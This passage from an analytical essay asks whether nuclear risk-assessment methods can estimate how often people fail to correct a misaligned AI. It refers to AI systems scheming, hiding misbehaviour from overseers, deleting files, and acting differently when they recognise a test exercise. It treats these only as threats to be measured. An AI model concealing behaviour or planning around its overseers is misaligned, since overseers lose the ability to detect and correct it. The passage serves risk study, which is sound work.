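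The missing denominator is harder to deal with, because AI has no counterpart to INL's count of single failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that measuring how prone models are to scheming would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which can't be obtained from public posts. Estimating P(B given A) requires less data, because its denominator is only the number of episodes of A, whether or not people corrected them.

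Even this smaller count would be badly distorted if it came from public reports. Suppose people correct 900 of 1,000 episodes but not the other 100, so the true failure rate is 10%. If 5% of the corrected episodes and 20% of the uncorrected ones become public, the failure rate in public reports would be 31%. If uncorrected misbehaviour usually goes unnoticed and only 1% of it becomes public, that rate would be 2%.

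The best reply is that developers may already hold a much fuller count. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. A random sample from those records, including episodes that staff corrected without trouble, would give a far better denominator than posts on X. Companies might be reluctant to share the sample with a regulator. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which acts as a trusted third party because of such reluctance. The sample would still miss any misbehaviour that developers failed to detect.

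Precursors may also differ from the target in the respect that matters most. We learn little about a system that can plan around its overseers for months from an agent that deletes files and then admits it. Nuclear analysts accept imperfectly matched events from other plants because they would otherwise have to rely on judgement alone. AI developers could also create evidence that matches the target more closely. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model with controlled trials, such as those that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. A developer could similarly train a model to misbehave on purpose and count how often a second team manages to correct it. That would be worth doing, but it would leave most of the objection unanswered, because the model would have only the skill at concealment its trainers had managed to give it and might behave differently if it recognised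 the exercise.

AI systems also change much faster than pumps. INL updates its estimates every five years, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine major model releases in a five-month study period. Murray and colleagues leave incident reports out of their estimates partly because a report about one model may provide little information about the next. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI systems to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

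An analyst can respond by discounting old episodes and updating whenever something important changes. Most workshop participants preferred updating after such changes, which could include the release of a much more capable model, to updating only on a fixed calendar. But discounting also limits how much evidence can accumulate. If an episode loses half its weight every six months and new ones arrive at a steady rate, the total never exceeds about nine months' worth of episodes. Serious episodes are rare, so the prior for them would keep most of its influence indefinitely.

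### Why a nuclear beta factor should not be borrowed

If an analyst without data on AI used the engineers' default beta factor of 10%, the estimate would appear to allow for dependence but would barely change. For two reliable pumps, that default can raise the joint failure probability a hundredfold. For two premises that each have a probability of 0.4, it raises the joint probability only from 0.16 to about 0.17, although the true figure could be as high as 0.4 if one cause decides both.

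Alpha factors are no better, because the average α2 varies twelvefold even between types of nuclear equipment. It also varies by cause. Ma and colleagues found values for environmental causes up to 1,500% higher than the ordinary α2 for the same equipment and type of failure. If an α2 for generators is a poor guide to strainers, we can't learn anything from it about whether people could correct a misaligned AI.

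### Habits that do carry over

Nuclear analysts' habits are more useful here than their numbers. The first is to name shared causes before assigning probabilities. Suppose one analyst puts P(B given A) at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.6. Both think correction would fail 10% of the time if the system can't hide its behaviour and 70% of the time if it can. They then disagree only about whether a deployed misaligned system could hide its behaviour. The first analyst's estimate implies a probability of 1/3, and the second's implies 5/6. Researchers can study that question, whereas the figures 0.3 and 0.6 alone would give the analysts little to work with.

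Publishing the score for each episode lets critics challenge individual judgements. Shaffer Shane and colleagues published their rubric and the prompt they gave the scoring model, so another team can rescore the matplotlib incident and see where its scores differ. For P(B given A), analysts would also need to publish the more dangerous version of each episode they imagined, since much of the score depends on it.

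Forecasters should report the prior weight with the prior mean, because two forecasters with the same mean can update by different amounts. If both start at 0.3 and then see one clear failure of correction, a forecaster with a weight of 2 would move to 0.53 and one with a weight of 50 would move only to 0.31. Stating the weights in advance also makes it harder for either forecaster to decide afterwards that the failure didn't count.

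Sensitivity results should cover the scores and P(A) as well as the prior. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with its evidence and the confidence behind it, so that analysts can tell which estimates to revisit when something changes. In the invented example, an analyst who reports a joint probability of 17% should add that it would be 7% if all three scores were 0.1, and should explain why they are not all 0.1.
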